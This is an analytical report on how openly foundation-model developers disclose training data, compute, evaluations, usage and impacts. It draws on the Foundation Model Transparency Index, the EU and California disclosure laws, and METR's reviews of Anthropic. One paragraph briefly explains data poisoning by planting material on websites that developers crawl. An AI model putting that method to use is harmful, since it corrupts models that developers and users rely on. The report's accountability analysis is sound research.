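Most companies give little or no argument for withholding this information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic says the information is proprietary and withheld to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledges that it does not disclose the information for 33 indicators. Google does the same for 30 but sometimes gives a specific reason, so its answers are the most useful for evaluating the case for secrecy.

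Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. The reasoning is that a developer that has used works without permission would give their owners evidence by naming the source, and would get little in return. This is a convincing explanation of how companies behave. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement shows how much can be at stake.

Fear of copyright suits is a poor justification for withholding data sources, because the owners of the works are among the people with the strongest claim to the information. Secrecy also doesn't fully protect a company from lawsuits. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, although Anthropic had not published a list of the sites it crawls. And fear of copyright suits can't explain why a company would hide its energy use or the wages of its data workers.

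Google argues that competitors could work out its approach if they knew the amount of computing together with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data. It adds that "bad actors" could combine these details to reverse engineer the model and find security weaknesses.

The claim that combined figures reveal more than separate ones is true. For the most common type of language model, a standard rule of thumb relates the training computation (C, in arithmetic operations) to the number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in training (D):

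C ≈ 6 × N × D

Anyone who knows two of a model's parameter count, training data size and training compute can estimate the third. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed training compute of 6.00 × 10²³ operations and a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. If the model went through that corpus once, it had about 83 billion parameters, and the two disclosures would have revealed its approximate size even if AI21 Labs didn't intend them to.

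But this argument only supports withholding enough figures to prevent the calculation. A developer could publish the amount of computing and keep both the model's size and the amount of data secret. Google published none of the three in a form that earned a point. Its argument also depends on competitors learning something useful. Knowing the size of a rival's model might save a well-funded laboratory some experiments, but it would not reveal how the rival filtered its data or designed its post-training, which are much harder to guess.

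The security claim is even weaker. Google does not explain how knowing the number of operations would help someone attack a model, and it is hard to see how it would. Its warning about data poisoning is more plausible. If attackers know which websites a developer relies on, they can plant material there for the next model to learn from. They can't alter data the developer has already collected, so waiting until after training to publish the list would reduce the risk, but some would remain because developers often return to the same sites.

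Google says the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental impact. That is a good reason to be careful when comparing companies, but a developer can still publish an energy figure and explain its method, as IBM did. Competitors could use that figure to estimate the amount of computing, because the power and speed of common chips are public. The estimate would be rough, since the index accepts energy figures rounded to one significant figure and outsiders don't know how efficiently the developer used its chips.

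Google also regards the total cost of a model as highly confidential business information. That description seems fair, because a competitor or a large customer could use the figure to set prices or negotiate a contract. Whether the public's interest in the figure outweighs that risk is a political question, which a company's own view should not settle.

### How far IBM's example goes

IBM earned all 34 upstream points. Wan and colleagues contrast this with Midjourney and Mistral, and argue that industry conditions allow companies to disclose nearly everything or nothing at all, so the differences mainly reflect each company's choice.

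IBM's example disproves the claim that no company can disclose this much without unacceptable harm to its business, but it doesn't show that a frontier developer would lose as little by doing so. IBM's figures describe an eight-billion-parameter model that cost $10 million, and a laboratory that spends hundreds of millions would gain little by copying it. IBM also sells to businesses that care about where a model's data came from, so disclosure helps its sales. Some of its points on the index came from denials that not every competitor could truthfully make.

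DeepSeek and Meta are more relevant in some ways, because their flagship models were much larger. DeepSeek disclosed its hardware and training time, and Meta disclosed its chip-hours and carbon emissions. But both companies released their weights, so competitors could already see the models' size and design. Writer kept its weights private and earned every point for compute, but its model was cheap. No company in the 2025 edition has a closed frontier model and discloses a great deal about how the model was built, so nobody has tested Google's argument under the conditions where it is strongest.

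The sensitivity of a disclosure depends on the question. The name of a web crawler or the pay of data workers is no more sensitive for a large model than for a small one, so a frontier developer could answer as IBM did, or more fully. The same is probably true of carbon emissions, which Meta published for a model far larger than IBM's. But the mix of subjects in the data, the methods of filtering it, and the division of computing between research and the final training run become more valuable to competitors as the model improves. IBM's willingness to publish these details is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI or Google would lose by doing so.

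### What the EU and California require

Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data, whether or not they choose to take part in an index. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of the content used to train any general-purpose AI model, a category close to the index's "foundation model". California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) covers generative AI systems available to people in the state.

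| Information | Index (2025) | EU summary | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | The five largest of each kind | Sources by category, including the websites crawled | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Amount of data | One significant figure | A broad range | Number of data points; ranges allowed |
| Licensed data | Suppliers and payment | Limited detail | Whether the developer bought or licensed data |
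| Synthetic data | Five largest sources and their purpose | Specific fields in the template | Whether the developer used it |
| Data workers' pay and conditions | Yes | No | No |
| Computing, energy and cost | Yes | No | No |

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a developer must publish the summary by the time it puts the model on the EU market, both on its own website and wherever it publicly distributes the model. The duty began in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Enforcement for older models starts in 2027.

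The EU template is stricter than the index about web crawling, for which the index requires only the crawler's name and a way to opt out, but it is looser about quantities. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, a critique by the European think tank Open Future, objects that the Commission accepts broad ranges instead of the precise figures that Open Future had recommended in its own proposed template. A developer could therefore comply with the law and still not earn the index's point for data size.

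California's law lists 12 topics, including whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). Neither of these has its own indicator in the 2025 index. The law also applies to systems released since January 2022. But it requires only a "high-level summary", and Crowell's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, points out that it never defines "high-level". The law sets no penalty of its own, though the state could probably sue under its general law against unfair competition.

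The public would learn nothing about wages, energy or cost from either law. The rules on data may also fall short. Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that current policies often miss their aims because their designers paid too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective. The co-authors include Klyman and Bommasani of the index team and Ho of its advisory board.

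### What developers had published by late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published the training data disclosures required by California law by January 1, 2026, the first deadline. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the filings from OpenAI and Anthropic described their data in broad terms and did not name particular datasets. OpenAI's filing covers its systems together and groups the data into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. An illustrator could not learn from it whether a model was trained on a particular drawing.

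xAI published a similarly general document but also sued to block the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. The state replies that it requires only high-level facts about a product and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. Given how little detail the published disclosures contain, the state has the better of that exchange so far. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later, Popular AI reports.

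In Europe, developers were slow to comply. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral at first published only brief descriptions of their data, far less detailed than the template requires. The number of summaries rose quickly once enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 by August 7, 2026 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026), and its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 by early December.

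AIAL grades the summaries from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method. Nine of the 13 companies in the 2025 index had published at least one summary that AIAL had graded.

| Company | Points for data in the 2025 index (of 17) | Transparency grade | Usefulness grade |
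|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2 | C+ | C+ |
| Google | 4 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 1 | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | 0 | C to C+ | C |
| Mistral | 0 | C | C |
| Anthropic | 3 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 5 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 3 | D+ | D+ |
| Midjourney | 0 | D | D+ |

The law clearly brought out information that the index had not. Mistral, xAI and Midjourney earned no points for data in 2025, and all three have now published summaries. But the grades are mostly mediocre, and they vary much less than index scores do across the industry. Small open developers did best. The French company Pleias received the highest grades, and the Swiss consortium's Apertus was close behind.

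The graders have their own views on how much companies should disclose. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article about the research, says that Mozilla supported it and calls the new rules the best chance yet to see what goes into leading models. But some of the findings do not depend on those views. As of August, AIAL had found no developer that named the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly asks for them. Most developers said they used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but did not say which version, so outsiders could not check which pages were in it. Mistral did not identify its crawlers, which makes it harder for website owners to block them.

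Other summaries were vague about what the companies had done. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content, and Google published a single document for a whole family of models. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The AI Office has begun to respond, sending developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity, and that the EU's technology commissioner did not name the companies.

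IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers in the 2025 index, are on AIAL's other list, which covers 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which AIAL could not find one. The list includes four models from IBM's Granite 4 series and Writer's Palmyra X5 and X6. AIAL calls this analysis preliminary, and its researchers had trouble finding several summaries that did exist. Palmyra X5 was Writer's flagship in the 2025 index, so it may be old enough to qualify for the later deadline. The newer models do not qualify, and if IBM has published no summaries for them, it has not yet met the legal requirement, even though it answered every upstream question in the index.

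## What developers withhold about tests, use and effects

Secrecy about training data also makes test results harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether a model was trained on the test questions. In the 2025 edition, every company except Midjourney published tests of what its model could do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that others would need to repeat those tests. No company reported its train-test overlap, the extent to which the test questions appeared in the model's training data.

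### Published results and the means to judge them

The 2025 list has similar questions about a model's capabilities, its risks, and the safeguards that the developer adds in post-training.

| What the company disclosed | Capabilities | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of those it trained for, considered or added | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Test results | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests | 2 | 1 | 0 |

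*Number of companies, out of 13.*

More companies published capability results than said which capabilities they had trained for. By contrast, nine companies listed the risks they had considered, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

Wan and colleagues attribute this difference to incentives. Good capability results help sell a model, while publishing a risk could help a customer sue over harm by showing that the developer knew about the risk. This explanation is plausible for most of the industry, but it doesn't account for why OpenAI and Anthropic, which could lose a lot in lawsuits, were among the four that published.

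IBM was the only company whose risk tests outsiders could repeat. It reported scores from 0.81 to 0.87 in seven categories, including deception, violence and leaks of personal information, on a scale where higher is better. A researcher can put the same questions to another model and compare the two. But a hospital can't tell from the scores whether 0.81 on leaks of personal information is good enough for patient records. The scores are also for Granite 3.0, an earlier version than the flagship.

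### How train-test overlap inflates a score

Suppose two companies give their models the same test of 100 questions. The first model's training data happened to include 30 of the questions with their answers, and the model gets all 30 right. It also gets half of the other 70 right, for a total of 65. The second model saw none of the questions and gets 60 right. The first model appears better, but it gets 50% of new questions right, compared with 60% for the second.

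If the first company had disclosed the overlap, readers could have corrected for it. Let s be the published score and o the share of questions that were in the training data. If the model answers all of those correctly, its score on the remaining questions is:

(s − o) ÷ (1 − o) = (0.65 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.50

This correction is the most pessimistic one, because a model doesn't memorize all of its training data and would have answered some of the 30 questions correctly anyway. A more useful disclosure would give separate scores for the questions that overlap with the training data and those that don't.

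Training data can overlap with tests without anyone intending to cheat, because many popular tests are on public websites and developers crawl the web for data. When the data is secret, only the developer can measure the overlap. To do so, it has to search an enormous collection of text and decide whether a paraphrase or translation of a question counts as a match. But developers already run software over their data to filter it, so the difficulty is probably not the only reason overlap goes unreported. The developer also has to pay for the search, and may then have to report a less impressive score.

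IBM earned 28 of the 30 points in the model domain. It missed the points for train-test overlap and for the code to repeat tests of its safeguards, which no other company earned either. Test designers can reduce overlap by keeping their questions private or by writing new ones after a model's training ends, but this doesn't help readers interpret a company's results on older public tests.

### Risks, outside evaluators and safeguards

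AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI were the five companies that named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. Google, Meta, Alibaba and xAI were among those that did not. With the names, readers can look into an evaluator's expertise and its other business with the developer.

A separate indicator covers outside bodies that evaluated the model before release. Judging by the published scores, only IBM and Writer earned the point. This is weak evidence that their models had more outside testing than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because a developer can also earn the point by stating that no outside body evaluated the model.

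Seven companies disclosed risk thresholds, the levels of risk at which they would delay or cancel a release. Only four companies published the results of their risk tests, so at least three of the seven gave readers no results to compare with their thresholds.

Fewer companies disclosed information about their safeguards as the questions became more specific. Eight companies listed the safeguards they had added in post-training, and five of those explained which risk each one addressed. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point for showing whether their safeguards worked. A customer who sees only a list cannot tell whether a safeguard stops 95% of dangerous requests or 40%, or how many harmless requests the model also refuses.

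More recent research has found similar gaps in developers' own reporting. The 2026 AI Index (Stanford HAI, 2026) found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' reporting on social impacts is sparse and often superficial, and that it has declined on bias and environmental impact. Academics, nonprofits and other independent groups covered bias, harmful content and uneven performance more broadly and rigorously than developers did.

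Outside testing can supply some of the information developers leave out, but outsiders usually have to test the finished product. With a closed model, they cannot compare its behavior before and after the developer added safeguards, so they cannot measure the safeguards' effect.

### Why rules are easier to publish than numbers

Once a model is in use, companies disclose much more about what they allow than about what happens.

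| Subject in 2025 (indicators) | Mean, all 13 companies | Mean without IBM and Writer | Companies with no points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for products and customers (5) | 75% | 71% | 1 |
| Acceptable use policy (5) | 69% | 67% | 0 |
| Model behavior policy (4) | 67% | 66% | 1 |
| Monitoring after release (7) | 43% | 34% | 4 |
| Impact (7) | 29% | 18% | 4 |
| Usage data (5) | 25% | 13% | 6 |

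The averages understate the contrast because some of the indicators mix rules with numbers. Every company earned both points for stating who may use its model and for what purposes, and these make up 26 of the 45 points that companies earned for their acceptable use policies. Companies earned 19 of 39 possible points on the other three indicators, which cover how a company enforces its policy, how often it does so, and how the rules differ between regions.

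The usage data subdomain also covers policies on handling user data, and OpenAI's only point there was for its policy on retaining and deleting that data. It earned no points on how much people use its flagship model, what they use it for, or which countries they use it in.

A company has to publish its terms of use if it wants customers to follow them, and Wan and colleagues point out that published terms also help it defend itself in court. Its legal department can write the terms once and revise them occasionally. But to report usage figures, the company must continuously collect data from its own apps, its API and the cloud services that resell the model. It must also decide how to count a person with two accounts, or a business customer whose software sends a million requests a day.

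Usage figures are also more sensitive. A breakdown by sector or country could show competitors where demand is growing, and a contract may forbid a developer from naming its largest customers. Privacy is a weaker reason for silence, because a company can publish totals and broad categories without revealing anyone's conversations. Anthropic has published an analysis of a million consumer conversations and another of the economic tasks people use Claude for. Wan and colleagues call Anthropic a leader on usage data for this reason, although it earned only three of the five points. These analyses show which uses are most common, but readers would also need the total amount of use to work out how many people are involved.

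Figures on incidents and enforcement can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Suppose two services each have 10,000 serious violations a month, and one detects and acts on 8,000 while the other detects and acts on 500. If both publish the number of violations they acted on, the first seems to have 16 times as much misuse. The services could make these numbers more informative by explaining how they look for violations and by checking a random sample of conversations to estimate how many they miss.

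Social media companies have faced the same difficulty for years and still publish enforcement figures. The index team had these reports in mind when it wrote the acceptable use indicators, and cites Meta's as an example. Meta's experience with Facebook and Instagram suggests that it knows how to produce such figures. Yet it earned only the two points that every company earned in this subdomain, so it received no credit for enforcement statistics on Llama 4.

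### From people affected to products and customers

The 2023 edition had seven indicators on impact. Four covered how many applications used the model, which market sectors those applications belonged to, how many people the model affected, and where in the world people used it. The other three covered usage reports, ways of monitoring usage, and redress for people the model had harmed. The ten developers earned about 11% of the available points on these indicators.

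Some of these questions may have had no good answer. If a bank uses a model to help assess loans, the developer sees one business customer and a stream of requests. The model may affect thousands of applicants, but they have no account with the developer and may not know the model exists. The developer would need the bank's records to count them, and every other customer's records to produce a total.

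The 2025 indicators on impact cover things a developer is more likely to know. Four cover the developer's five main products that use the model, the monthly users of those products, the five main outside products, and the five largest business customers. Another covers the split between consumers and businesses, and a sixth covers the largest government contracts. The last covers whether the developer has published an assessment of the model's benefits. Only the indicator on the developer's own products comes from the old list.

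The impact score rose from 11% to 29% in 2025, but the new questions are easier to answer, and developers can now earn points for information that somebody else holds. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs earned 17 of the 26 impact points awarded. The other ten companies together earned nine, or 13% of the points available to them.

The new questions are more practical but less directly about effects. A list of the five largest customers would help a regulator decide where to start asking about effects on the public, but it would contain no information about the loan applicants. The index has an indicator for an assessment of benefits but none for an assessment of the harm a model has done since its release, although it has a separate indicator for misuse incidents under monitoring. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI has published significantly more than Anthropic on some subjects that no indicator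 covers, such as mental health impacts after release.

### What the maker of a downloadable model can know

The EleutherAI critics objected that the makers of a downloadable model can't track how people use the copies. This is a sound criticism of the original questions about everyone affected by a model.

Openness explains much less about the 2025 results. Open developers earned 28% of the available points for usage data and impact combined, and closed developers earned 26%. IBM and AI21 Labs earned 16 of the open group's 17 points.

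Alibaba and DeepSeek earned no points on either subject, though both run a consumer app and an API alongside their downloadable models. They can count the users of those services just as OpenAI can. Meta, which also runs a consumer app, earned one point. The objection covers only other people's copies of the models, so it doesn't excuse these companies from reporting on their own products.

Missing usage data is a bigger problem for the public than for the scores, because a developer that truthfully says it lacks the data still leaves everyone else without it. Some of it could come from the cloud companies that host downloadable models, or from surveys of businesses and consumers, but the index doesn't score those sources.

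### Disclosure in 2026

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), published in April, gives a later view of many of the same subjects. Google, Microsoft, IBM and other technology companies founded Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, and the report assesses some of them. The report covers 13 organizations, nine of which are also in the 2025 index. The other four are Microsoft, Cohere, Stability AI and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research group. According to Smith (2026), the report reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and other reports and examined 19 processes.

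The report rates progress over the past year on four practices. The leading organizations made "significant" progress in sharing information about usage. They made "moderate" progress in supporting research on social impact, in reporting incidents and policy violations, and in sharing user feedback. The rest of the field made only "limited" progress on incidents and violations. These ratings aren't comparable with the index's percentages, because a company that disclosed almost nothing a year earlier can make significant progress and still disclose very little.

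Partnership on AI concludes that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. This uneven coverage extends to particular subjects:

- Developers have warned of risks to entry-level workers, but they have published no research on labor sourcing or the abuse of workers.
- They report AI-generated or uploaded child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown.
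- Some voluntarily report security incidents, while often overlooking broader harms to users and society.

The difference between child abuse material and other misuse probably reflects the law. Child abuse material has an established definition, and US online services must report it to a national clearinghouse when they learn of it. No comparable arrangement exists for most other kinds of misuse. Interviews in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* support this explanation, suggesting that companies often give disclosure low priority unless it helps customers adopt a product or satisfies a regulator.

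A shortage of methods is a less convincing explanation. Partnership on AI's earlier report, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, collected more than 70 examples of how organizations gather and document information on impact. The 2026 report adds that companies hosting their own services can track how and why people use their models without compromising privacy. But it says existing guidance is hard for makers of open models to put into practice.

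The most detailed disclosures about misuse have been case studies. In September 2026 Anthropic published a threat intelligence report on misuse it had disrupted. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes some of the cases, including a domestic surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards, and the development of guidance, navigation and control software for conventional weapons in Yemen.

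Such cases show governments and other developers what to look for, but not how common the misuse is or how much of it the company missed. Allison-Hope and Wallace want AI companies to report on a regular schedule, with standard topics and consistent methods, as in financial reporting. Both have an interest in the subject, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope has it as a client. But their proposal would address the main weakness of case studies by letting readers compare companies and follow the same figures from year to year.

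### What evaluators and governments see

Companies also share information privately. Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires little public disclosure specifically from foundation model developers, and its Code of Practice only encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document. The index has an indicator for whether a developer coordinates with governments after release, but a company can earn that point without publishing what it tells them.

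Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for private access. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information on computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It has instead given "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and publishes its conclusions. Such access has an advantage over a scorecard, because an evaluator with internal data can check a company's claims, which the index team does not do.

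The first large test of this arrangement came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of its evidence, which included data on training and computing, test scores for internal models, forecasts, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

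Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

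The public therefore learned METR's conclusion and roughly what kind of evidence was missing, but could not check the reasoning. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Anthropic still had a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could make the acceleration worse.

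METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on private access to cover AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

An evaluator can also reveal weaknesses in what a company has told the public. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. Anthropic's next risk report, in August, said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The consultant Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that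 version.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but readers of the public version could easily have thought that Anthropic was well below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but also considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public would probably not have learned this from Anthropic's own report.

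METR's findings would not earn Anthropic any points on the index, because the scorers accept only official company communications. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions as a necessary condition for it, but argues that Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Lawmakers could then act on the evidence, but customers and independent researchers would see it only if Congress published it.

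## How scores have changed since 2023

The mean score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. These differences may reflect changes in what developers disclose, but the mean can also move when the team revises the indicators, scores different developers, or obtains its reports in another way.

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
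| Developers | 8 stayed, 2 left, 6 joined | 9 stayed, 5 left, 4 joined |
| Reports | Developers wrote all 14, after a public search in 2023 | Developers wrote 7 of 13 |
| Disclosures | About the same flagship model for 3 of the 8 that stayed | About a new flagship model for all 9 that stayed |

### The rise in 2024

The 2024 rise is the easier one to interpret because the indicators and scoring standard stayed the same, and the turnover of developers had little effect on the average. The eight developers in both editions gained an average of 19 points, from 39.4 to 58.3, while the overall mean rose by 21. Stanford CRFM (2024) reported that the lowest score rose by 21 points and the highest by 31.

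Part of the gain came from information that the companies had not previously made public. Bommasani and colleagues counted 233 pieces of new information across the 14 developers, covering an average of 16.6 indicators per developer. Some of these disclosures earned no point. AI21 Labs, for example, wrote that most people on the internet are wealthy, young and male, which did not meet the standard for describing who had created its data. The new information that did count added an average of 14.2 points per developer, so without it the 2024 mean would have been about 43.7.

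New information therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the rise. Most of the other third came from material that was already public when the 2024 process began. Developers had published some of it since the first edition, and the team had probably missed some of it in 2023. For example, both editions scored AI21 Labs on the same model, Jurassic-2. The company's score rose from 25 to 75, according to The Decoder's *AI companies make progress on AI transparency* (2024). About half of the 75 points came from new information, which leaves about 37 from public information, a dozen more than the team had credited a few months earlier.

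The gains were also uneven. AI21 Labs (+50), Hugging Face (+32) and Amazon (+29) accounted for nearly three-quarters of the total gain among the eight developers, and the median gain was 13. Hugging Face's increase compares different projects, since the 2023 edition scored BLOOMZ and the 2024 edition scored StarCoder, a code-writing model that Hugging Face built with other partners. OpenAI gained one point, for explaining that it had withdrawn its detector for AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

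Disclosure about computing improved most convincingly. The average compute score rose from 17% to 51%, as six developers newly disclosed how much computing they had used and four disclosed their energy use. The rise in the average data labor score, from 17% to 50%, is less convincing, because the 2024 average would have been 36% without the three developers that said they used no outside data labor.

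Developers disclosed less in some areas even though scores rose overall that year. The score for access to training data fell from 20% to 7%, and Google's score on data, out of ten, was two points lower for Gemini than for its previous flagship.

### Who lowered the mean in 2025

Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and six of them were also in the first.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change since 2024 |
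|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| **Mean of all nine** | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| **Mean of the six in every edition** | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 | −10.8 |

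The nine companies' mean fell by about six points, while the published mean fell by 17. The rest of the fall came from changes in which developers the team scored.

| Reason for the change in the mean | Points |
|---|---|
| Five developers left, with an average of 62.6 in 2024 | −2.6 |
| Anthropic and Mistral scored lower, without writing their own reports | −4.7 |
| The other seven returning companies scored lower on average | −1.4 |
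| Four newcomers joined, with an average of 21.5 | −8.5 |
| **Total** | **−17.2** |

Most of the departures' effect on the mean score comes from BigCode, the collaboration behind StarCoder. It had the top score of 85 in 2024, but the index's team limited the 2025 edition to companies. Without BigCode, the 2024 mean would have been 55.8 instead of 57.9.

The newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) matter more to the decline in the mean score. Their low scores are evidence about transparency in the industry, but they do not show that any developer became less transparent. The 2024 mean covered only developers that volunteered, and xAI had declined to take part. If the five developers that declined that year had averaged 21.5, as the newcomers did in 2025, the 2024 mean would have been about 48. The mean for volunteers alone fell much less, from 57.9 in 2024 to 54.1 in 2025.

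The average score of the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell by even less, from 56.0 to 54.1. IBM and Writer gained 47 points between them, which offset most of the 60 points that the other five lost. The median score of the seven fell from 56 to 41. The nine returning companies all scored between 41 and 75 in 2024, but ranged from 18 to 95 a year later. Although seven of the nine scored lower, the wider spread of scores describes 2025 better than a general decline in disclosure does.

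### Harder questions and easier ones

Even the six-point fall among returning companies reflects changes in the questions as well as in disclosure. In 2023 and 2024, for example, OpenAI earned three of six points for basic facts about GPT-4, two of them for the model's kinds of input and output. The 2025 list combines those two facts with the model's size, components and architecture in one indicator, and a developer must disclose all of them to earn the point. OpenAI did not earn that point for o3. Its score on capabilities fell from five out of five to one out of four. It still published its test results, but two of the three points it missed were for repeatability and train-test overlap.

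OpenAI therefore scored seven fewer points on these two subjects, which accounts for half of the fall in its total score. It may have published much the same kind of information about o3 as it had about GPT-4. Across the industry, the average score for capabilities dropped from 89% to 40%, although nearly every company still published results.

The team also removed questions that nearly every developer had answered. The 2025 list drops two indicators about user interfaces on which developers had averaged 93% in 2024. One was whether people are told they are dealing with an AI.

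Other changes pushed scores up. For example, the average impact score nearly doubled, from 15% to 29%, with easier questions. The new list was probably harder overall, since the team deliberately raised the standard on several indicators, but nobody knows by how many points. Wan and colleagues could have estimated this by scoring a few of the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators, or the reverse, but they published no such comparison.

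Compute scores can be compared across years more fairly than those for any other subject, because the team changed the compute questions relatively little. The average rose from 17% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, then fell to 26% in 2025. Companies new to the index explain only a small part of this fall, since the nine returning companies averaged 30% in 2025. IBM and Writer earned 18 of those nine companies' 24 points, and the other seven earned six of the 63 available to them. AI21 Labs had gained six of the seven compute points between 2023 and 2024, but it earned only two of nine in 2025. The small changes to the questions are unlikely to explain all of these declines, so companies probably became more secretive about compute.

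Wan and colleagues expect scores to rise in a 2026 edition because the EU requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. That edition does not seem to have appeared as of early December 2026. It will be much easier to compare with the last one if the team keeps the current indicators.

### Whether the progress of 2024 was undone

Stanford HAI announced the 2025 results under the headline "Transparency in AI is on the Decline", and Stanford University (2025) stressed an urgent need for policy interventions. Wan and colleagues write that the fall in scores reversed the progress of 2024 "back to the 2023 levels". On the project's website, Bommasani and colleagues qualify this by adding that not all companies became less transparent.

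The Decoder's coverage of the 2024 edition reported the two mean scores and noted that all eight returning companies had improved, which gave readers a better basis for comparison than the 2025 headline did.

Among the six companies scored in every edition, the mean score rose by 18 points in 2024 and then fell by about 11, leaving roughly 40% of the gain. This group is the best test of the claim that scores are "back to the 2023 levels", and on this measure the claim is too strong.

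But almost all of the remaining gain comes from AI21 Labs, which scored 41 points higher in 2025 than in 2023. The other five companies averaged 38.0 in 2023 and 38.4 in 2025, so the claim is almost exactly right about their average. Individually, it fits only Google, which gained one point. Amazon gained 27 and Anthropic gained 10, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta lost 23.

Two differences between the editions complicate this comparison. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would hide some progress, but five of the six companies also wrote their own reports in 2025, which tends to raise scores. For the sixth, Anthropic, the team compiled the information from public sources in both years. Anthropic's ten-point gain is therefore better evidence of progress than Amazon's larger one, although Anthropic had a longer exchange with the team before publication in 2025.

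The order of the six companies has nearly reversed. In 2023 Meta was first and OpenAI second. By 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second to last, while AI21 Labs had risen from fifth to first. Google was third both times.

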